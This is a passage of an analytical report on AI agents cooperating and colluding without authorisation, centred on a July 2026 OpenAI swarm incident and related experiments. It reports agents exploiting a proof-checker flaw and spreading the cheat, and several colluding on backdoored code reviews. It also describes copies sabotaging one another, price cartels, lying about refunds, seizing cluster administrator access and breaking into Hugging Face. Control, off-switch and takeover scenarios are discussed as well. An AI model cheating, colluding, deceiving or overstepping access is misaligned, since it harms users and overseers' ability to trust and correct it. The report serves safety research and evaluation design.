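The 14% figure understates how willing the agents were to cheat, because most never learned of the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) used it. These 38 weren't a random sample, though, since agents that read the library closely were more likely to find the flaw.

At first, the cheat spread without any agent trying to help another. The system put the false proofs in the library, and agents looking for good techniques worked out how those proofs had passed. Later, agents also spread the cheat through private messages. In a log of who used the cheat, this could look like deliberate cooperation, although prover-theta could have been working only for itself.

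The reasoning of the agents that switched to cheating fits the reward hacking explanation. The system locked each problem to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so honest agents lost problems to cheating agents that had done far less work. One agent saw that the available problems were running out and decided to cheat faster. Another saw that others had cheated without consequences and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The others' success was real evidence that nobody was enforcing the rule, so this agent's decision wasn't conformity in the strict sense.

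The whistleblowers used the same channels to resist. An agent called prover-beta examined the library, realised that the proofs were false and warned three other agents in private messages. It also asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats, and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited but declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the problem and quit. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested technical fixes.

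None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback tool that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

The Next Web concludes from the paper that cutting off communication would have stopped the agents from auditing one another but not from cheating. That is true of prover-theta, which discovered the flaw by itself. But removing the library would probably have slowed the spread of the cheat, since other agents found the false proofs there. The designers faced a trade-off, because a library that anyone could read both spread the cheat and exposed it.

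These agents objected far more than the July agents did. Differences between the models may explain some of that, but the incentives also differed. The July agents weren't competing with one another for passes, whereas in the DeepMind experiment every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. Some objectors demanded that the organisers reopen the problems, which could have benefited the objectors themselves. Prover-rho's protest is harder to explain by self-interest, because Prover-rho left.

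One whistleblower, prover-phi, suspected that the researchers had planted the problems to test the agents' alignment. It was apparently wrong, but an agent with that suspicion might object because it thinks objecting will earn approval. The experiment doesn't show how many of the others thought the same, but 100 instances of one model with the same rule did split into cheats and objectors. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

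### Picking a friendly reviewer

Reviewing each other's work gives agents another opportunity to collude. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* describes a simulation in which agents wrote code and reviewed one another's submissions. Some agents had an incentive to get code with a backdoor (a deliberately hidden weakness) through review. Six of the seven models acted on the incentive and submitted impaired code in roughly a third to three quarters of attempts, while GPT-5 largely refused.

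Saboteurs from several model families asked other saboteurs for reviews 29 to 39% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. This suggests they chose reviewers who shared their incentive, which fits mutual benefit better than loyalty to copies of themselves. The preference was modest, though, and most requests still went to agents that were not saboteurs.

### Copies with conflicting jobs

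In the July swarm, agents running the same model had separate tasks that rarely conflicted. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which the tasks were incompatible. Three instances of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

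Anthropic found that, with every model it tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and in other runs all but one agent gave up.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Agents that made peace often apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In some runs, though, even a Mythos agent first won by force, then undid the damage and negotiated.

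These fights are evidence against the idea that instances of a model automatically act as one party. They don't rule out the weaker idea that agents care about peers they recognise as copies, because these agents didn't know at first who was interfering with their work. The behaviour fits agents that put their own users' instructions first, and the same disposition could have produced the harmony in July.

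Some of the truces were also bad for the users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agents for Go and TypeScript lost to the one for Rust and gave up the jobs their users had assigned. The Rust agent had privately looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The agents had cooperated to settle a dispute that their users didn't know about and might have wanted to decide themselves.

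Anthropic's other experiments show that agents can act alike without cooperating. Agents running the same model in similar contexts tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one coding project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could communicate, agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered everyone's reward. Without the reasoning behind the copy argument, similarity can lead agents to all defect as easily as to all cooperate.

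Agents that shared a limited job queue also flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anderson warns that a group can be unsafe even when its members seem safe individually. Here, a habit that might do little harm in one agent became a serious problem when all of them had it.

Cooperation was much more stable among agents selling goods. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where they paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, sellers undercut one another until their prices are close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public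 listings.

All of the sellers earned more at higher prices, so none of them needed to care about the others to cooperate. The public listings also made undercutting easy to notice. Both conditions favour reciprocity, which in this case left customers paying higher prices.

Agents also failed to cooperate when they had good reason to. Anthropic gave groups of four a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents had nothing to gain by keeping facts to themselves, but they may not have realised which facts mattered, or others may have ignored those facts once a consensus had formed. A low rate of helping is therefore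 poor evidence of selfishness unless the experimenter has checked that the agents know how to help.

Coordination on large projects varied between generations of Claude. Anthropic asked swarms to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but combined few of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a lot of code and got most of their changes accepted.

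Appointing one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take its assignments made little difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that swarms are effective because of a chain of command, though it doesn't show whether the agents obeyed.

### Price-fixing and the training behind it

The clearest claim that a particular kind of training affects how agents treat one another comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500, runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's work for Anthropic, describes an Arena prompt that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents.

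Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and the company found no instances of it lying about refunds or trying to gain power over competitors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, which behaved better in Vending-Bench 2 but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest reasoning effort, it finished with an average of about $3,000, compared with almost $11,000 for Opus 4.7.

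This supports the view that agents bring habits from training into new settings, and that training for one purpose can affect how they treat others. But Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of two models that differ only in this training, and Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Opus 4.8 may have colluded less partly because it was worse at business. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did.

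The price-fixing that remained looks like reciprocity. Opus 4.8 often threatened other agents with a price war if they sold below the agreed price. The July record contains no such penalties, but Opus 4.8's threats suggest that this isn't because models in general can't keep track of who has broken a deal.

Andon Labs thought Opus 4.8 seemed worried about getting caught when it declined to collude. In one case it called a deal "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. A model that avoids collusion only because it expects a penalty could change its behaviour once it concludes that nobody enforces the rules, as the converts did in the DeepMind experiment.

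Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, partly returned to deceptive negotiation and attempts to control competitors. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models formed cartels at the same underlying rate.

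In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. A larger share of its emails were also about coordination. In one run it described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later considered proposing it under the name of "market stabilization". Its behaviour depended on how it described the deal to itself, much as Qwen and Claude responded to Zeng and Rudzicz's descriptions.

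Agreements don't always hold, either. Vending Times (2026) describes a later simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and soon began to coordinate prices. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Sol had itself suggested a minimum price and then sold below it.

Sol agents were only a small part of the July swarm, and their incentives there differed from those in the vending simulation, where an agent could win customers by breaking a promise. An agent on the July board gained nothing when another agent failed.

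## What each explanation implies for risk and repair

OpenAI's first repair lasted only a few days. On 5 July 2026, after the agents' traffic had taken down the shared package store, its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges there and removed exposed credentials. The team later rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. Another team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating, and they treated the problem as a set of security holes. By 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks had found another way to leave messages, by creating directories whose names other agents could read.

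The repair closed the holes but didn't change why the agents looked for them. A developer who misjudges those reasons could make the same mistake again. For example, removing every impossible task should work well if agents joined the board only because they couldn't pass. But if training taught them to help any peer they meet, the habit would survive this fix and could reappear wherever agents share a workspace.

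### Repairs if the agents wanted to pass

If the agents were pursuing a score, the developer should fix the tasks and the scorer, and let agents say when they can't solve a task. Fixing the tasks will never be enough alone. OpenAI tries to correct faulty training tasks, but it struggles to ensure that agents can solve every task as intended, because its training is so large and its infrastructure fails too often.

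Fixing the scorer would not have been enough in July either. If OpenAI had told the agents that nothing would check how they got their flags, the agents could have stopped their research and passed by cheating. If OpenAI had added the check the agents feared, they would have been as stuck as they already thought they were.

The agents also needed a better option than cheating. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and an agent with an impossible task thinks a cheat has a 30% chance of working. Reporting the task as broken is then the better choice only if it earns more than 0.3. If the grader also subtracts 0.5 for a failed cheat, cheating earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 on average, so even a small reward for an honest report is enough.

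But a grader that gave 0.4 for every such report would also encourage an agent to give up on a hard but possible task that it had a 20% chance of solving. The reward therefore has to be limited to broken tasks, which are difficult to identify. Even OpenAI and ExploitGym's creators arrived at different figures for how many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible.

Anderson argues that adding another AI grader to catch bad behaviour won't solve the problem while that behaviour still brings high reward. Models would be under pressure to behave badly in subtler ways, or to collude in hiding bad behaviour from the grader. This objection is strongest if the agents are reward-seeking, because they would then try to satisfy the new grader too, and might behave well only where they expect it to check.

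### Repairs for trading, group loyalty and deference

If the agents were trading favours, a developer could make favours harder to return by giving each agent a new name for every task, limiting how long any two agents stay in contact, and hiding who contributed what. Under the rule for direct reciprocity, a favour is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. Cutting that chance to 5% would discourage an agent from risking its own run for a modest benefit to someone else. But the gain from a finished tool might be 100 times the loss from posting it, and sharing it would then be worthwhile at any chance above 1%. These measures would also do nothing about the trip-wires, whose makers could not expect anything in return.

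If a group reward taught the agents to help, the developer should change how training divides reward. It could reserve shared rewards for agents that are meant to work together, and add training tasks in which an agent discovers strangers and does better by leaving them alone. Reducing the team's share of the reward would not be enough on its own. Even a small share rewards a sacrifice by an agent with no chance of passing, as in the earlier five-agent example. Such agents would still learn to sacrifice themselves, so the developer would also need to give them an honest way to stop.

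If deference explains the behaviour, the repair is to teach agents whose requests to accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, distinguishes corrigible agents, which let people with legitimate authority over them correct them or shut them down, from submissive agents, which follow any instruction, including a malicious one. The July agent that took a stranger's "GO" as authorisation was submissive in this sense.

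The agents' cryptographic signatures would not have helped, because a signature proves who sent an order but doesn't prove that the sender had any right to give it. According to the survey, the developer, the company deploying an agent and the user may all have a legitimate claim on its behaviour, and ranking those claims is partly a question of governance. The survey describes designing agents that obey legitimate authority but resist misuse as an unsolved problem.

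If the agents cooperated because they were copies of the same model, a developer could try to prevent it by putting different models in the same group. The evidence for this repair is weak, because models in the experiments described earlier also colluded with models from other companies.

### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI's plan allows for more than one diagnosis. The company identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Besides the graders that reward safe stopping, it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other environments teach models to stay within their original task and permissions during long runs, even after they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive agents. OpenAI is also using reward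 models throughout reinforcement learning to discourage unsafe behaviour, and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run.

These changes most directly address score-seeking and deference. They don't alter how OpenAI divides reward among agents that work together, so they would only partly address a habit of sacrifice that agents learned from a group reward.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards while the company ran smaller tests.

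Some evidence suggests that repairs of this kind can work. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This shows that the model behaves better in that setting, but it doesn't show that the model's dispositions have changed. In an earlier case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and turned its observed failures into new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in everyday use.

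Tests built from past failures are best at catching similar failures. To learn which repairs fix the cause, investigators would need to run the models and study their training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to do both. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, such as escaping from a test environment or fabricating results.

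### How the risks differ

The explanations also differ in where they predict the behaviour would stop. The table treats each one as if it fully explained the behaviour.

| Explanation | If scores stopped mattering | What the agents might help with next | What could make many agents fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing its own test | They would stop | Anything a grader seems to reward | The same broken task or false belief about the scorer |
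| Trading help | They would stop, unless they wanted something else from one another | Anything for which they need partners | A setting where many agents can repay favours |
| Group reward | They would continue | Whatever the group needs | A group that takes up a harmful project |
| Deference | They would continue | Whatever the sender asks | One widely read instruction |
| Copy argument | They would stop | Any goal that each copy already has | The same reasoning in every copy |
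| Shared identity | They would continue | Whatever the group takes up | Messages that lead agents to see themselves as one group |

Score-seeking seems the easiest of these to contain, because it gives agents no reason to do anything they don't expect a grader to reward. But in July, agents pursuing a score did a lot of damage even though they were wrong about how to get it. Deference carries the most open-ended risk, because the harm depends on who sends the instructions. An outsider who found a way to post on the agents' board might have been able to direct some of them.

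Anderson would worry less if the unauthorised cooperation came largely from subagent training than if agents had learned it as a general strategy from reinforcement learning. One reason to agree is that a developer can change one part of its training more easily than it can stop cooperation from being rewarded across thousands of tasks.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a second incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test. According to Anderson, instances of the model also coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Unauthorised coordination is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson considers this case less serious and notes that Anthropic probably does similar subagent training, so the case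 doesn't settle which kind of training is responsible.

### Many agents failing at once

Anderson argues that goals which appear only in certain situations can also lead to AI catastrophe, because many instances may meet the same situation and misbehave together. Much of the worry about catastrophe instead concerns a model that secretly pursues one bad goal in every situation.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents misbehave each day, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the agents respond to the same trigger, all 1,000 misbehave on about one day in 100 and none do on the other days. Both cases average 10 a day, but a monitoring team that can handle 30 misbehaving agents would be overwhelmed in the second.

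Anderson describes two ways this could happen. A bad idea could spread from agent to agent, as seems to have happened when July agents justified the attack by pointing to their peers. Or many agents could go wrong separately after encountering the same thing in their environment, such as harmful text in a company's shared code. The July agents shared a package store, and many had read the same paper about the scorer, so some of their behaviour could have matched even if they had exchanged no messages.

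The evidence is mixed. Most agents on the board joined the attack, but they were a small share of those OpenAI launched, and Anderson concedes that they were probably already looking for ways to cheat. He also cites research that found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though he suspects that experimenters struggle to simulate it realistically.

Anderson concludes that developers should monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different model family, so that agents and monitor are less likely to fail for the same reason. He also concludes that showing the model has no consistent hidden goal isn't enough to show that a group of agents is safe. He still regards correlated failures as less dangerous than deliberate plotting by agents that share such a goal.

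### Agents that accept control alone but not together

A group can also escape human control even when none of its members has a bad motive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove this in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, using a model in which an agent can act immediately, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. An agent counts as corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as the other two options.

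Waiting is useful because the human knows whether the action would do good, but the human sometimes chooses badly. Let μ be the benefit the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that benefit (the standard deviation of a normal distribution), and β how erratic the human's choices are. A single agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

A confident agent, or one with an erratic overseer, would rather decide for itself.

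In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. Both agents want the company to profit. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. When σ and β both equal 1, the limit is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below that limit, each agent is corrigible on its own. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The table shows the profit the first agent expects.

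| What the second agent does | First agent launches | First agent asks the manager | First agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps its campaign | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Asks the manager | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Launches | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.48 |

The first agent prefers to ask the manager only if the other campaign is certain not to run. Otherwise, if it asks, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, so both bypass the manager.

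The problem disappears if the total profit is the sum of the two campaigns' profits, because one agent's decision then doesn't change what the other contributes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group. They found failures under many other ways of combining the results.

In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations' cyber-defence systems, which get 6 points each if both wait for human approval and 3 each if both act immediately. Neither gains by acting if the other waits. But if the other acts, waiting gets only 2 points, so mutual suspicion is enough to produce the worse result.

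The analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously and can't communicate, so it doesn't explain the July attack. It does show that repairing agents' motives has limits, since the advertising agents aren't cheating, trading favours or obeying each other. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the agents' contributions are roughly additive, or rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting.

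### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Anderson also expects swarms to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for reasons he calls formation, drift and selection. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that picks up a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. And when people or accidents destroy swarms, those with the most persistent goals are most likely to survive or re-form.

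He concedes that the evidence from July is mixed. The agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the formation argument predicts, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects more capable agents to get stuck mainly on ambitious goals. That may be true of well-made tasks, but agents with modest goals will still get stuck on broken ones.

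Anderson says the swarm didn't drift from its unambitious goal of beating the test. But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That access would be useful for almost any goal, including cheating on a test, so it doesn't show that the agents had adopted a more ambitious goal.

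The agents that rebuilt the message board were mostly new instances starting from nothing. A tendency in the model had survived, and OpenAI had been training that model while the earlier board existed. If the board's return reflects selection, training is therefore the more plausible route. Anderson also warns that accounts of such incidents will end up in future models' training data.

Cotra's assessment is more alarming. In her personal account of the investigation, she writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. She bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation, their long-running projects and their attempts at deception. She argues that another jump of that size could motivate agents to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company. Writing in August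 2026, she thought the leading models would probably be capable of this within six months. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

Cotra's forecast is about the first step, not a takeover within six months, and "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement. How worrying the forecast is depends partly on the agents' motives. Agents that only want to pass a test have little use for a permanent hidden base, but agents loyal to a group might want to keep the base running and help the group's later members.

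OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report describes it as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. That combination may become more common, because developers want persistent models and increasingly run them in groups, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't keep every task free of faults. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the incident might be the clearest warning anyone ever gets.

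### The cost of suppressing cooperation

A developer could reduce many of these risks by training agents to ignore one another, but agents often need to work together. OpenAI trains and sells systems in which several agents divide a task, and it does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself.

Teaching agents to resist one another can also backfire, as it did when Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents. Anderson adds that an agent trained to resist manipulation may keep its current goal and become harder for people to correct. Cutting communication would remove a check, since agents in the DeepMind experiment used their shared channels to expose cheating as well as to spread it. In July, another agent's veto on the board stopped a plan to email a researcher.

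The important distinction is whether someone with authority has allowed the agents to cooperate. OpenAI contrasts permitted teamwork on one task with the July agents' cooperation across different tasks, which isn't quite right because some July agents had the same task and still weren't supposed to help each other. A well-trained agent could also treat a peer's message as information rather than as an order. For example, it might use a colleague's bug report but refuse the colleague's request to attack another company. This wouldn't protect it from false information, but it would let agents work together usefully without generally obeying each other.

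### When the harm matters more than the motive

Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents were selfish, loyal or obedient. Some people therefore think the label matters much less than the harm, and they are right about emergency response. Under OpenAI's new rules, escalation depends on how severe the behaviour is, with triggers such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff don't need to work out why the agents did it. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

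Several of the most useful precautions work under every explanation. Isolated sandboxes limit what agents can reach, regardless of why they act as they do. OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The motive matters when the developer has to decide whether it is safe to restart the agents, as OpenAI had to in early July.

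## How to design evaluations for groups of agents

A developer deciding whether to restart its agents would want to test them together, but few published tests cover groups of agents. AI companies usually release a model with a system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson could name only two kinds of multi-agent testing in system cards: Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation with competing vending machines, and a set of basic tests of group capabilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

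The Arena can expose price-fixing or threats among a few rivals, but it bears little resemblance to the July test, in which many agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to interact. A system card would also have missed the main July model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is right.

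### What single-agent tests miss

Testing one agent can show whether it cheats when it gets stuck, but not whether 1,000 agents will find one another or what they could do together. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, which had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude subagents. Testing any one of those subagents would have shown it doing acceptable work.

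*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, none of which can occur in a test with only one agent.

Groups aren't always more capable, though. Anderson cites Anthropic's finding that swarms discover about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that process the same amount of text. He expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond. To measure what a group adds, an evaluator therefore needs to compare it with the same number of agents working separately and processing the same total amount of text.

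Evaluators normally record each agent's score. They also need to record the group's result, any harm to outsiders, and who helped whom and what the helper gave up. They should measure the group's result by how much work the agents did properly. If they count passes instead, a cheat that spreads to every agent will look like excellent teamwork. In July, harm to outsiders would have included the break-in at Hugging Face, which no agent's score reflected.

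The helper's loss from helping is the hardest of these to measure. An evaluator could again restart runs from just before the decision, many times with the help and many times without it. The difference in the helper's pass rate is its loss, and the same comparison for the recipient gives the benefit. This takes too many runs to do for more than a sample of the most important decisions.

### Colosseum

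These measurements are much easier to make on small problems with a known best answer. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses such problems to look for collusion in teams of agents that are meant to cooperate.

Each agent controls one or more choices, and a formula F gives everyone's combined choices a score, which the team should maximise. In one version, the agents represent software engineers, and each may claim one task. The team gains points for each task it completes, with more for urgent ones. It loses points when an agent takes work that doesn't suit its skills or when two agents claim the same task. Each agent knows only its own penalties, so the agents discuss their plans for several rounds before they choose.

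Because F is known, the researchers can calculate how far the team fell short. The overall regret is

F(best choices) − F(actual choices)

In practice, they may use the team's result in ordinary runs as the comparison when they can't find the true best. They also calculate a regret for each agent, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition advantage compares the agents suspected of colluding with the rest:

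average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

A positive result means that coalition members came closer than the others to the best result available to them.

Suppose four agents, A to D, each choose one of six tasks, and a duplicate claim earns nothing. The team does best if C and D take the two tasks that suit them most. Instead, A and B privately agree to take those tasks. They then falsely tell C and D that two of the remaining four tasks are also taken, so C and D settle for worse ones.

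| Agent | Earned in the team's best allocation | Earned after A and B collude | Most it could have earned, given the others' choices | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 22 | | |

A and B each gain 2 points while the team loses 10. The overall regret is 32 − 22 = 10, and the coalition advantage is 2 − 0 = 2.

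Now suppose A and B take the same two tasks but don't lie about the spare ones. C and D take the spare tasks and earn 5 each. The total is 26, still 6 below the best, and A and B earn as much as before. But every agent has done as well as it could given the others' choices, so the coalition advantage is 0. An evaluator who relied on that measure alone would miss the collusion, so overall regret and each agent's earnings matter too.

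Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents collude without being told to. They gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel and didn't suggest what to use it for. They tested 19 models with and without the channel, ten times each, and had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The channel raised the average rating by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real change. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, and according to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude. But if the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time. In a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, the advantage rose for GPT-4.1 mini, but that model was chosen because its first result was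 high.

The private channel changed what the agents said much more clearly than what they did. Nakamura and colleagues call one form of this mismatch "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude and then make ordinary choices. Kimi K2 agents told to collude gained little even when the researchers let them choose first, so they passed up better options. In other cases, a pair gained an advantage although its messages looked innocent. An evaluator who only reads messages will therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real collusion. Messages alone don't prove altruism either. In July, KAM1196A wrote that it would honour its promise, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

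An agent's role can matter as much as its intentions. In a hospital version of the problem, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Evaluators should therefore test the same coalition in different roles before concluding that it is harmless.

Colosseum would need changes before it could be used to analyse a swarm like the one in July. It assumes the evaluator knows who is in the coalition, and its agents make their choices once instead of over several days. The private channel also gave two agents more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A third condition, with an additional channel that every agent can read, would help to separate them.

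### What unintended contact does to the statistics

Colosseum's agents were meant to talk to one another. When agents make contact without the evaluator's knowledge, they also undermine the statistics.

An evaluator who launches 1,000 runs usually counts each as a separate piece of evidence. If agents share tips, their results start to resemble one another, and each additional run adds less information. Let n be the number of runs, m the number in each group, and ρ the correlation between the results of two agents in the same group. If ρ is 0, knowing how one agent did says nothing about another in its group. If ρ is 1, the whole group passes or fails together. The effective sample, meaning the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average, is

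n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The (m − 1)ρ term appears because each agent's result is correlated with those of the m − 1 others in its group. With 1,000 runs in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the effective sample is 1,000/10.8, or about 93 runs. The table shows how this affects the margin of error if half the agents pass.

| Correlation within groups of 50 | Effective sample from 1,000 runs | 95% margin of error |
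|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 0.01 | 671 | ±4 points |
| 0.05 | 290 | ±6 points |
| 0.2 | 93 | ±10 points |
| 1 | 20 | ±22 points |

Putting all the agents in one big group is even worse. If they all use the same message board and the correlation between them is 0.2, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/0.2 = 5, however many agents the evaluator adds. The evaluator also can't measure the correlation from a single group, because that requires comparing groups.

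Adding runs in new groups can narrow the margin of error, but when agents share solutions, the pass rate still won't measure how well each agent solves the task alone. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 2% of the time. If 50 such agents work on it and any that succeeds shares the solution, all 50 pass whenever at least one solves it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The average pass rate therefore rises from 2% to about 64%, although no agent has become better at solving the task. A model that solves it 10% of the time alone but doesn't share solutions would appear much weaker.

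Contact between agents can also lower scores. In July, agents spent their budgets on research for the board, and some ended their runs early to do experiments. The benchmark score then depends on individual ability, luck in finding the board and willingness to help. Evaluators can't correct for this without knowing which agents influenced which others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, changed its procedures after Mythos 5 agents acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, and introduced live monitoring of runs. Live monitoring also has a statistical benefit, because staff can stop an evaluation before contact between agents spoils the remaining runs.

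### Keeping the explanations apart

Preventing contact between agents keeps them from distorting a measure of individual ability by helping each other, but an evaluator who wants to know why they help each other has to allow contact under controlled conditions.

Some tasks should be impossible, and the evaluator should know which. At least a fifth of the July tasks were impossible by accident. AISI also describes a cyber evaluation that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

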